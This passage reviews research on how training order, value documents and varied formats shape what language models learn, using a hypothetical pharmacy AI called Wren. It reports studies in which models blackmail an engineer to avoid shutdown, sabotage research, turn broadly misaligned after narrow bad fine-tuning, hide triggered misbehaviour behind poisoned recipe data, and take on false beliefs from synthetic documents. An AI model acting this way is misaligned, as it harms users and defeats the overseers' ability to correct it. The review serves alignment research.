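For a developer with a limited number of articles about Wren, these results favour trying them just before post-training. That is much cheaper than repeating pretraining, and the developer can revise the articles and try again. The case for starting earlier depends on whether the effects of early documents survive later training better, and the evidence is mixed even for documents added late. OpenAI found that the effects of documents from the same collection tended to disappear after it trained a larger model to reason, and it did not settle whether adding them earlier would make the effects last longer. Geodesic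 Research, which ran the original study, now describes alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution". *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that a motive learned from 190 million tokens of documents gave way when just 2% of the later fine-tuning examples favoured a competing one.

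## Training stages in sequence: what later training keeps or overrides

Each stage of training changes the same weights, so a later stage can strengthen, preserve or undo what the model learned in an earlier one. When researchers swap the order of two sets of preference data, the set that comes last often has more influence. Documents about a motive can shape what a model learns from later demonstrations, if those demonstrations fit more than one motive. A small number of later examples can override the documents, but no published experiment shows how much of that override happens because the examples come last.

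### Helpfulness and harmlessness in either order

In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a version of Llama 3 on two sets of 10,000 response pairs, one favouring harmless responses and the other helpful ones, in both orders. They measured how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests and, for ordinary questions, how often a judge preferred its answer over a comparison answer. The table gives the results for ordinary DPO, which *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) also reports.

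| Training | Harmless responses | Helpful win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither set | 46.7% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% | 63.1% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% | 57.8% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 56.5% | 72.3% | 64.4% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 75.1% | 62.4% | 68.7% |

Each objective did better when it was trained last, harmlessness by 18.5 points and helpfulness by 9.9. Recency is a plausible explanation, because the learning rate rose to the same peak in both stages and so gave the later data no advantage. But the second stage didn't erase the first. A model trained on harmlessness and then on helpfulness still gave far more harmless responses than one never trained on harmlessness.

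The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper reports no repeat runs for this comparison, and another of its tables gives 66.5% harmless responses for what appears to be the same harmlessness-first run. With that figure, training on harmlessness last instead of first raises the share of harmless responses by only 8.5 points, and the two orders have almost the same average.

Lin and colleagues propose a method that limits the second stage to changes that should have little effect on the first objective. It reduced the effect of order on harmlessness to 4.6 points, but helpfulness still scored about 9 points higher when trained last. They call the method robust to training order because the averages are close, but a developer picking an order would still have to choose between a more helpful model and a more harmless one.

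Training on an objective last isn't always an advantage for that objective. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on four pairs of objectives in both orders. For each objective, they measured the share of response pairs on which training had strengthened the model's preference for the better response, so 50% means no overall change. In one dataset, when harmlessness training came first, harmlessness scored 67.0% right after that training and 61.4% after helpfulness training. When harmlessness training came second, the final score was only 59.7%, because helpfulness training had first lowered it to 41.1% and harmlessness training didn't fully make up the difference.

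In a second dataset, harmlessness didn't fall when helpfulness training followed (95.6% before, 95.9% after). In *OrthAlign*, the harmlessness data came from a related collection, but the harmless rate fell from 90.4% to 56.5%. The two studies used different helpfulness data and different tests. Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed pairs of responses, and a model can still prefer the safe response in such a pair while writing more harmful responses itself.

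They also found that the gradients of the two objectives were almost perpendicular during the second stage. Later training therefore seems to weaken an earlier objective mostly through drift, rather than by pushing directly against it. This evidence comes only from small adapters.

### The case for documents before demonstrations

In those experiments, both stages used the same format and each had its own objective. When developers put documents about values before demonstrations, they aim instead to change what the model learns from the demonstrations.

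Wren's five hundred conversations could be explained by either honesty or fear of lawsuits. A model already trained on articles about Wren's honesty can fit the conversations by strengthening a motive it has learned. If the model were trained on the conversations first, it might learn fear of lawsuits, and training on the articles would then have to change that motive.

Kutasov and colleagues give two further reasons. If a model has learned Claude's character in detail, fine-tuning it on a few of Claude's traits may bring out the rest. They also think that in situations safety training doesn't cover, a model acts like the AIs described in its pretraining data, some of which come from science fiction. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

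These arguments are about order, but the experiments that support them mostly compare models trained with the documents to models trained without them. They don't show what would happen if the same documents came after the demonstrations.

### The same examples after different documents

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the idea under the name Model Spec Midtraining. In one experiment, some models first trained on documents that linked a liking for cream cheese with affordability, and others on documents that linked it with America. All then trained on the same examples of favouring cream cheese. The original study found that the first group came to favour affordability more generally and the second became more pro-American, as expected if the documents shape what models learn from the examples.

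Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models, with mixed results. Documents about America might make a model more pro-American whatever examples come next. To separate this from an effect on the later examples, they calculated:

T(documents, examples) − T(no documents, examples) − T(documents, no examples) + T(no documents, no examples)

T measures how strongly the model shows the trait. The result is positive if the documents have a larger effect on a model that also trains on the cream cheese examples. Testing six models on two traits gave twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were too close to zero to interpret. A model's results for the two traits often differed. Mistral Nemo had the largest result for affordability (0.199) and almost none for America (0.010), while Llama had the largest for America (0.160) and a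 slightly negative one for affordability. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of this inconsistency may be due to chance.

The approach looked stronger in a second experiment, which used scenarios where an AI can reach its goal through misconduct. Baines and colleagues tested the models that the original study had released. Qwen2.5 32B misbehaved 67% of the time before this training, 48% after about 10,000 examples of good conduct with reasoning, and 3% when documents came before the examples. For Qwen3 32B, the rates were 51%, 14% and 11%, so adding the documents made little difference.

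Baines and colleagues then retrained the models, replacing some of the good examples with responses that broke the rules in the documents. When 2% of the examples were bad, Qwen2.5's misconduct rose from 6% to 31% if it had been trained on the documents, and from 44% to 65% if it had not. At 20%, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as it had before any of this training. Training on the documents still reduced misconduct at every share of bad examples tested, but by much less than the original study had reported. Baines and colleagues trace the disagreement to the original chart, which starts at about 50% misconduct with no bad examples, although the original study elsewhere gives 5% for that condition.

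### Documents and reasons in Claude's training

Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of training a Claude model on documents before a short stage of ordinary chat training. They trained one version without the documents and another on a large collection of documents about Claude's constitution, plus fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In a scenario where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the first version blackmailed the engineer 65% of the time and the second 19%. The constitution doesn't mention this scenario and the stories weren't about blackmail, so the improvement reflects some generalization.

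The content of later demonstrations also made a large difference. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turns down an opportunity for misconduct. This lowered its average rate of misconduct in three similar scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts showed the same good conduct but the visible responses also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of this data lowered the rate to about 1%.

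A much smaller set of conversations, totaling three million tokens, also brought the rate down to about 1%. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the AI itself has no opportunity for misconduct. Before training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

To test whether these gains last, the researchers trained four versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning. One had previously received only ordinary chat training. The other three had first trained on the constitution documents, and then one each on the same ordinary chat data, data about harmlessness, and conversations about the model's values. These three kept their advantage throughout reinforcement learning, and the researchers report that document training and reinforcement learning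 strengthened each other's effects.

However, the tasks in that reinforcement learning were chosen to reward harmlessness, so the later stage encouraged the same values as the documents. None of the four versions was trained on the documents last. The experiment therefore shows that the effects of early documents can persist when later training encourages compatible values. It does not test whether they would persist if later training encouraged conflicting values, or whether the documents would work better at another point in training.

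### After reasoning training

OpenAI tested a later stage with no safety content. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini and 230,000 of the documents by Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens. They trained one version of the model on documents about well-behaved AIs, another on documents about misaligned ones, and a third on none of the documents. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions.

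On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models trained on aligned documents did best and those trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gap was smaller on textbook questions, which were slightly further from the documents.

Seven chat tests covered situations further away, including deception in real ChatGPT conversations and compliance with the Model Spec. The aligned and misaligned documents gave similar results on five of them. The misaligned documents led to better behaviour on a sixth, which tests concern for human well-being. The aligned documents led to better behaviour only on the seventh, blackmail, where Kutasov and colleagues also found a benefit.

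Both models trained with documents scored at least as well on every chat test as the model trained without them. The researchers suggest that training on documents of either kind about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily in reinforcement learning. If so, the topic of the documents mattered rather than the values in them. On tests where the models act as agents, such as coding tasks that are impossible without cheating, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

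The reasoning training didn't simply erase the effect of the documents, since that effect still appeared afterward on questions close to the documents. The models may never have learned much from the documents that applied to realistic conversations. The researchers also note that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that they tested only one kind of document.

### Two motives for the same choice

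Baines and colleagues designed a more direct test of later training that competes with earlier documents. In an invented world called Dispatch, an AI assigns trading runs to crews. It can follow a charter for sharing work fairly among qualified crews, or choose the cheapest crew. The charter never mentions cost.

The model first trained on documents describing AI dispatchers with one of the two motives, mixed equally with ordinary text, then on 100 million tokens of general instruction data, and finally on 8,192 example assignments. In the basic version, both motives lead to the same choice in every example. In one example, the job has a difficulty rating of 4, and only a crew called Kest has enough skill for it. Kest's quote totals 405 coins and the next cheapest is 510, so the charter and profit both favour Kest.

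The researchers then tested the model on assignments where the motives conflict. They repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured one motive. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter after reading 190 million tokens of documents.

| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
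|---|---|---|---|
| About following the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About maximising profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the final training examples were ambiguous about motive, the documents from earlier training largely determined the model's motive. Their influence had also lasted through 100 million tokens of instruction data, so later training doesn't override earlier documents just by coming afterwards. Before the final stage, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter in only 33% of cases, partly because many of its answers were unusable. The ambiguous examples taught it the task and brought out the motive described in the documents.

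The 164 examples favouring profit removed nearly all of that effect. In Wren's case, the same share would be ten of the five hundred conversations. Charter-following also fell in two smaller Gemma models, from 75% to 5% in the one with 27 billion weights and from 65% to 9% in the one with 12 billion. Training GLM on a billion tokens about the charter instead of 190 million helped only slightly, leaving charter-following at 17% after the conflicting examples.

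The result was less extreme in the opposite case, where the documents favoured profit and 2% of the examples favoured the charter. The model still chose profit more often, by 46% to 38%. Only the first case is therefore a reversal, although the paper describes both that way.

The 164 conflicting examples have more influence than their 2% share of the data suggests, because they are the only examples in the final stage that distinguish between the motives. Such examples had a large effect even when there was no earlier motive to override. In the model that had read unrelated text, 164 examples favouring the charter raised its rate from 37% to 77%.

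Conversations with the models would not have revealed the change. After the conflicting examples, the model trained on charter documents knew the charter as well as before and was about as likely to say that it preferred following rules to making money. The crew favored under the charter cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one on average. After the ambiguous examples, the model followed the charter at every price difference the researchers tested, but after the conflicting examples, it did so much less often as the difference grew.

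### Rules that later examples leave out

A developer can't demonstrate every rule, so Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach the rules that later examples left out. Seven rules in the charter can decide which crew gets a run. The documents covered all seven, but the final examples depended on only five. These examples all followed the charter, so they didn't conflict with the documents.

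Models chose correctly almost every time on the five demonstrated rules, with or without the charter documents. On the two rules that were not demonstrated, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM and from 26% to 37% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both models clearly learned something from the documents that they did not learn from the later examples, but neither applied these two rules reliably.

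Even this benefit came partly from demonstrations in the documents. About half of the documents worked through a specific assignment, and the rest described the charter in general terms. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with general descriptions of the same length, the documents helped less. The paper gives the reduction as "a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which could mean either the fraction of the benefit that was lost or the fraction that remained.

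In a separate experiment on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, documents with worked cases raised the rate of charter-following after training on ambiguous examples from 22% to 65%. Documents without worked cases raised it only to 37%. Some of the apparent benefit of explaining values first therefore comes from worked cases that demonstrate those values in document form.

Later training can also weaken rules that it never contradicts. The researchers invented a programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and large numbers need underscores. They trained models on documents about the language, then on solutions to coding problems. The solutions followed four of the language's unusual rules but never another four. The table shows how often the models followed each group of rules on problems that called for them.

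| Model | Solutions in training | Demonstrated rules | Rules left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 0 | 16.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemma 12B | 256 | 81.1% | 25.2% |
| Gemma 12B | 1,024 | 82.6% | 9.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 75.8% | 74.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 256 | 90.4% | 67.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1,024 | 91.2% | 49.6% |

As the models trained on more solutions, they became better at solving the problems overall but used the missing rules less, mostly working around them. For example, they multiplied two matrices with nested loops or lists instead of the language's own operator. One explanation is that a model trained on many solutions without a feature learns that solutions don't use it. If the same is true of values, fine-tuning Wren only on conversations about pharmacy mistakes could weaken what it had learned from articles about honesty with customers, even if every conversation was honest.

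The loss wasn't inevitable. In another experiment, a Gemma model that could reason before answering was trained first on solutions and then with reinforcement learning. At first it hardly used Python 4's rules, but its use of the missing rules rose to about 20% and its use of the demonstrated ones to above 70%.

### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks

The form of the later stage mattered in Dispatch too. For these tests, Baines and colleagues needed a model that could already reason, so they trained the base version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to the public chat version, which they call grafting. They then trained the combined model on ambiguous assignments, either by showing it the right choice or by rewarding it for finding that choice itself.

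When later training used demonstrations, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points according to the paper's text, or by about 20 according to its full table of results. When it used reinforcement learning without reasoning, the documents raised charter-following by only 8 points, and models with and without them both came to favour profit. The reward can't have taught this preference directly, since both motives earned the same reward in every task. The comparison is slightly uneven because the model without charter documents had trained on 50 million tokens of other text, against 190 million for the model with them.

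A model that reasoned before choosing followed the charter somewhat more often if it had read the documents, and reinforcement learning slightly reduced this advantage. In its written reasoning, the model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, and sometimes quoted the charter word for word, but it then often chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

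These results help reconcile Kutasov and colleagues' findings with OpenAI's. Early documents had a lasting effect when later reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, but made little difference in realistic situations when the later training rewarded only correct answers. The two companies also used different documents, models and tests, so the type of reward may not fully explain the difference.

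### How much comes from being last

The conflicting examples in Dispatch came last, but they also differed from the documents in ways unrelated to order. They were short conversations in the same format as the test. They showed the model what to do when the charter conflicts with a lower price, which the documents were not designed to address. The model also trained on the examples two to four times. Any of these differences could make 164 examples outweigh millions of tokens of documents, even if the documents came afterwards.

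One of the paper's appendices varies when a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trains on the documents. The usual version puts all of the instruction data after the documents. The second puts 90% of it before them and 10% after. The third uses grafting, so the documents and the instruction data have no order relative to each other. The paper charts the results but doesn't state which arrangement worked best. All three versions end with the same ambiguous examples, so they test the order of documents and instruction data. They don't show whether documents could override conflicting examples by coming later.

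The other appendix repeats the final fine-tuning several times from the same starting models, using 16 million tokens of documents. Most of the main results, including the fall from 90% to 13%, come from a single training run per condition. That 77-point fall is very unlikely to be chance, particularly since two other models showed the same pattern. The gain on the two missing rules in the 27-billion-weight Gemma model was only 11 points, so repeat runs would matter much more there.

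*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) shows how to isolate the effect of order, though it measures task accuracy, not values. In each comparison, two runs trained a model on the same two data sources, one after the other, in opposite orders. Both runs used the same examples, number of steps and seed. Other runs shuffled the two sources together. The hypothesis was that accuracy on a target task would be higher when the source that helped more with that task came last. For one pair, putting the more helpful source last raised accuracy by 7.75 points over shuffling, but the hypothesis didn't hold in general.

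Dispatch lacks a control that trains the model on the same 164 conflicting examples first, followed by the charter documents, the instruction data and the remaining 8,028 ambiguous examples. If the model then followed the charter about 90% of the time, coming last would explain most of the conflicting examples' effect. If the rate were about 13%, their format and content would be the better explanation.

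A version that takes less compute would change only the final stage, with the 164 examples in one block at either the beginning or the end of a single pass. This would keep the format and amount of data the same, but it wouldn't test whether documents can override earlier examples. Only the last and shortest part of training would need to be rerun, so researchers could repeat it with several seeds.

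## Changing the form of the content: broader values or surface patterns

A developer who doesn't know which order works best can train on several. They can describe Wren's mistake in one article that gives the reason first, in another that gives it last, and in a memo or a conversation. This method, called structural augmentation, adds versions of the same content that change the order, position or format but keep the meaning. Reordered rewrites greatly improved the recall of facts in small models, but there is less evidence on values. Models trained on varied forms often handle new forms well, but no published experiment appears to show that varying the form alone leads them to apply a value to new kinds of decision.

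### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that if training examples vary in form but keep the same content and teach the same behaviour, the model has to rely on the content. The behaviour it learns then depends almost entirely on content and carries over to any form. The rival hypothesis is that the model learns a separate pattern for each form, so training on eight forms teaches eight patterns, and the behaviour carries over to a new form only to the extent that it resembles one of those eight.

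| Test | If the model learns what the versions share | If the model learns more patterns |
|---|---|---|
| A format absent from training | About as good as in trained formats | Worse the less it resembles a trained format |
| A new position, such as a refusal late in a response | Little change | Weaker outside the trained range |
| A new topic or value | Better, if the versions share a general value and not just a topic | Better only where the wording or format is familiar |

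Earlier results are consistent with models learning both surface patterns and something broader. Models seem to store "A is B" and "B is A" separately, even after training on both. But when models were trained to recover from harmful text at varied points in a response, the effect carried over to how they began responses.

Even if the first hypothesis is right, the versions of a text have more than one thing in common. Every version of Wren's five hundred conversations involves a pharmacy and a mistake, and either honesty or fear of lawsuits could explain the behavior in all of them. Changing the form while keeping the meaning doesn't remove that ambiguity. Structural augmentation might make the learned motive independent of form, but only content where honesty and fear of lawsuits would lead to different behavior can determine which motive the model learns.

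The Dispatch experiment, in which an AI assigns crews either by a charter or by price, illustrates this limit. Baines and colleagues presented the example assignments in 90 templates, including memos, letters and tables, with the information in different orders, and kept ten other templates for testing. When every example followed the charter, GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew about 98% of the time in the test templates, but it was still unreliable on the two rules that the examples left out. When the examples were consistent with both the charter and price, which motive the model learned still depended on the documents it had read earlier, even with 90 templates.

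The ten test templates may have been similar to the others, since one model wrote all 100. The researchers also didn't train a comparison model on a single template, so it is unclear how much the variety helped. In a separate test, they varied the response format too, with ten versions per template, and found no major difference.

### When a format predicts a behaviour

Models are most likely to pick up on form when it predicts behaviour in the training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several odd behaviours of the open model Tülu 3 to patterns in its published training data. About 250 of the training examples correct a false premise in a question about an invention, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true premises in questions with the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning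 rod.

The team then trained models with different numbers of these examples. Using fewer reduced the mistaken denials, and so did adding questions in the same format with true premises. All of the models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises, so the added questions taught them when to object rather than to stop objecting.

Tülu 3 also responded to formatting that had no bearing on the question. In one of its mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. Many of the responses in that dataset called a Python library that the model could not run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model called the library 50% more often and got fewer answers right. Later reinforcement learning on mathematics did not remove this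 behavior.

These results suggest that a developer who puts safety data into new formats should put ordinary examples into those formats too. If the developer rewrites Wren's honest conversations as memos but leaves the ordinary training data as chats, the memo format becomes a cue for honesty. Kim and Kim saw something similar when a friendly opening that appeared only in safety examples led to more needless refusals.

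*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared weak (10%) and strong (90%) spurious correlations under SFT, DPO and a third training method. The stronger correlation often made the models worse, but not on every task.

### The same bad content as advice and as code

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* has the clearest test of how format affects broad behaviour. It took datasets that make a model behave badly in general and changed their format while trying to keep the content. It turned bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences into code, and insecure code into advice. For instance, a user's question about whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation became a request to complete a function with a field for the exercise routine.

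Across the models and datasets tested, changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. This is almost certainly a relative drop. One model gave misaligned answers only 4.48% of the time after training on bad medical advice, so its rate could not have fallen by 52.5 percentage points.

The paper is unclear about how changing the format of the insecure code affected misalignment. According to a figure caption, misalignment fell whichever way the format changed, but according to the introduction, the advice format produced more misalignment than the code format. The content also changed slightly. In the paper's example, the advice version dismisses the safer option as "unnecessary fussiness", while the original code only contains the flaw.

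The models' activations also support the importance of format. For each trained model, the researchers computed a direction in its activations that controls how misaligned its answers are. In Qwen2.5 32B, the directions learned from medical advice and from aesthetic preferences had an average cosine similarity of 0.80, although the subjects have little in common. The directions learned from medical advice and from the same medical content written as code had a cosine similarity of only 0.46, so changing the format altered what the model learned more than changing the subject did.

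Part of the drop in misalignment might come from weaker learning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misalignment usually increased as the loss on the training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on one dataset, and none gave clearly better behaviour at a similar loss. The recasting experiment does not compare models at equal loss, so it can't rule out this explanation.

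### Misbehaviour close to the training data

The same paper found that models misbehave less on prompts further from the training data, which may explain why format matters. The researchers used 822 chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They measured each prompt's distance as 1 minus the cosine between the original model's activations on that prompt and that model's average activations on the training prompts. They then sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and compared each group's average distance with the trained model's average score for harmful answers.

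Misbehaviour tended to fall with distance from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. A correlation of −1 would mean that misbehaviour fell with every step away from the data. Before the bad training, the correlation was only −0.07.

If the training had given the model a general evil character, a prompt's distance from the training examples should matter much less. The researchers tested this by instructing models without that training to be evil. On a broader set of 2,000 prompts, the average correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.08 for these models, compared with −0.75 for models trained on insecure code. The bad behaviour learned in training seems to weaken as prompts get further from the examples. If the same is true of good behaviour, adding formats would extend it to more kinds of prompts without making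 it general.

The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because averaging over groups hides the differences within them. The researchers also reported the result from the best layer of each model, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For three of the four datasets, though not for insecure code, prompts that left more freedom in how to answer were also closer to the training data, which could explain some of the correlation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found supporting evidence with a different method. Activations before training explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how well the trained model behaved.

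Distance also fails to explain the effect of small changes in wording. When the researchers added one or a few random tokens to the end of a test question, average misbehaviour had a spread of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale between the 200 versions. Distance from the training data predicted almost none of this variation. A model's response to a question can therefore depend heavily on meaningless features, and a test that uses one wording per question could easily miss this.

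### Benign examples that hide the bad behaviour

Mixing benign examples with harmful ones can confine bad behaviour to prompts that resemble the harmful examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Conditional misalignment* by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on model-written recipes. Every fish recipe included a poisonous ingredient, while recipes for other dishes were safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the mixture.

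None of the models gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions, and GPT-4o trained on the 20% mixture was as truthful as before on a separate benchmark. The researchers then changed the questions to involve the sea. The same GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with 0% for a road trip, and 4.3% of the time when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry. These rates are low, but the questions had nothing to do with recipes, so the model had learned something broader than poisoning fish dishes.

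In this dataset, every fish recipe was poisonous and every other recipe was safe. The safe recipes never contradicted the rule "add poison if the dish contains fish", and may have taught the model to apply the rule only to fish. Murray and colleagues' results suggest that safe fish recipes would work better, because they would break the link between fish and poison.

A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

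Training on benign examples after the insecure code may reduce misalignment more than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python prompt, this model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times its rate without the prompt but far below the rate for the mixtures. Both experiments used the same data sources and the same test, but the researchers did not match the amount of each kind of data, so the different amounts could also explain the lower rate.

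Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, reached a more favourable verdict on mixing. They spread benign examples evenly through four harmful datasets, in amounts from 1% to 50%. Randomly chosen examples reduced broad misalignment only moderately and made the model's answers less coherent. The researchers got better results by choosing examples that an aligned model finds likely and misaligned models find unlikely. Each example's score was:

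s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

L is the response's average loss per token, and ε is a small constant that keeps responses with an unusually low loss from dominating. If a response has a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones, its score is about 0.5. They also removed refusals, which had made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. Of the defences they compared, this selection gave the best overall results.

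The two studies are compatible, because Kaczér and colleagues measured broad misalignment on general questions, and Dubiński and colleagues also found that mixing works on such questions. Kaczér and colleagues also wanted the model to keep the narrow behaviour in the harmful dataset, because a company that offers fine-tuning should let customers teach a model unusual tasks. By this standard, a model that behaves badly only within its training domain counts as a success. The remaining question is how it answers unrelated questions that contain cues from that domain.

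### Training a model to ignore form

Consistency training makes the first hypothesis an explicit goal. It pairs a plain request with a version that adds an irrelevant cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. The model answers the plain request and is then trained to give the same answer, y, to the altered request by minimizing the loss −log p(y | altered request).

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied this to four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the models on questions from three collections and tested them on a fourth. The models became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer and remained at least as accurate on the unaltered questions. A variant that matched the model's internal activations on the two requests reduced this kind of agreement about equally well, but was less effective against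 prompts that disguise harmful requests.

Some of the benefit extends to new content. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack in which a list of harmless biographical facts leads a model to take on someone's identity. The researchers trained Gemma 3 27B on 200 prompts containing facts about Hitler, paired with the answers it gave without those facts. The model then stopped adopting the identities of 44 historical and fictional figures, 43 of whom had not appeared in training. Training on disguised harmful requests also made models less likely to agree with users' mistakes. However, three variants that matched internal activations worsened models' tendency to produce distressed responses after repeated rejection.

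These are the best results for the first hypothesis, but they concern resistance to cues more than the breadth of a value. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training makes existing good behaviour more robust and does not teach new good behaviour. Gautam and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it can also reinforce a model's existing misalignment. If Wren would hide a mistake when asked plainly, consistency training would teach it to hide the mistake however the request was worded.

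Refusals can also transfer between formats. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on two request formats, questions about an image and requests to locate something in it. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 78.0% of the questions before additional training but only 9.7% of the requests to locate something. Training that included refusals in both formats raised the rates to 92.9% and 96.5%.

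One of the models was trained without any refusals in the question format, yet it refused more harmful questions in all three domains tested. The transfer was probably easier because the models already refused most harmful questions. The original gap between formats is at least as informative as the transfer, because it shows that a model can refuse reliably in one format and hardly at all in another.

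### Content, and wording that defeats it

The content of documents may matter more than their form, as the title of *Constitutional Midtraining* suggests. In a brief summary of that study, Baines and colleagues report benefits in several settings, but smaller benefits when the model had to resist active pressure or when SFT conflicted with the documents. The benefit therefore seems weakest in the situations where a developer would most want a value to hold.

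Training content can also fail to teach the intended lesson. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) concerns models that fail to learn negations in their training text. A developer who writes "Wren does not hide its mistakes" could therefore strengthen the link between Wren and hiding mistakes.

The training loss may explain why. Part of the loss on that sentence is −log p("hide its mistakes" | "Wren does not"). The model can lower it by making "hide its mistakes" more likely after any text about Wren, whether or not the text contains "not". Nothing in the sentence penalises this shortcut, but ordinary text about Wren being honest would, because the model would predict the wrong continuation there.

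Labelling a whole document as false has a similar weakness. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on synthetic documents about false facts, with a notice that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still made the models believe the false facts more. Clear signs of falsehood weakened the implanted beliefs only for the most implausible facts.

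Dubiński and colleagues found a related failure when they tested inoculation prompting. This method adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model behaves well once the instruction is removed. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In most runs, the model almost never identified itself as Hitler without a system prompt. It did so nearly every time when the training instruction was restored, and often even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The model seems to have been influenced more by the words this last instruction shared with the training instruction than by its opposite meaning.

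Positive statements are therefore safer in documents about an AI's values. "Wren records every mistake in the log" gives the model the right words to predict, while "Wren never hides a mistake" works only if the model learns the negation. Rewriting the second sentence in other formats would not help if every version kept the negation.

### A decisive experiment

None of these studies keeps the content and the set of formats the same while varying whether each piece of content appears in one format or several. That comparison would test the first hypothesis directly.

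The experimenter could write 200 incidents in which an AI is honest at some cost to its operator, and train two groups of models on eight paraphrases of each, or 1,600 texts per group. The texts would use eight structures, such as news articles, memos and conversations, some giving the reason before the action and some after. In one group, all eight paraphrases of an incident would share a structure, with 25 incidents assigned to each structure. In the other, each paraphrase of an incident would use a different structure. Both groups would therefore read the same 200 incidents and 200 texts in each structure, and only the pairing of content with structure would differ. Ordinary texts would also appear in all eight structures, so that no structure predicts honesty.

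A third group would be trained on 1,600 texts, each about a different incident, spread over the same structures. This would show what the developer could gain by using the same amount of text for new incidents instead of new versions of the same ones.

The test would vary structure and value independently. Some questions would use the trained structures and others very different ones, such as a task where the AI operates a pharmacy's software. The questions would test honesty about mistakes, honesty on unfamiliar topics, or values absent from training, such as fairness or respect for privacy. If the models that saw each incident in every structure did better only on honesty in unfamiliar structures, variety would have made honesty less dependent on form without broadening the value. If they also did better on absent values, even in familiar structures, that would be strong evidence for the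 first hypothesis. If both groups did equally well on every kind of question, repeating the same content in several forms would have added nothing beyond exposure to those forms.

The comparison should use models that behave equally well on the trained incidents, and it needs repeated runs. If scores on unfamiliar questions have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, detecting a 10-point difference would take about four runs per group, according to the formula from the optimizer study.

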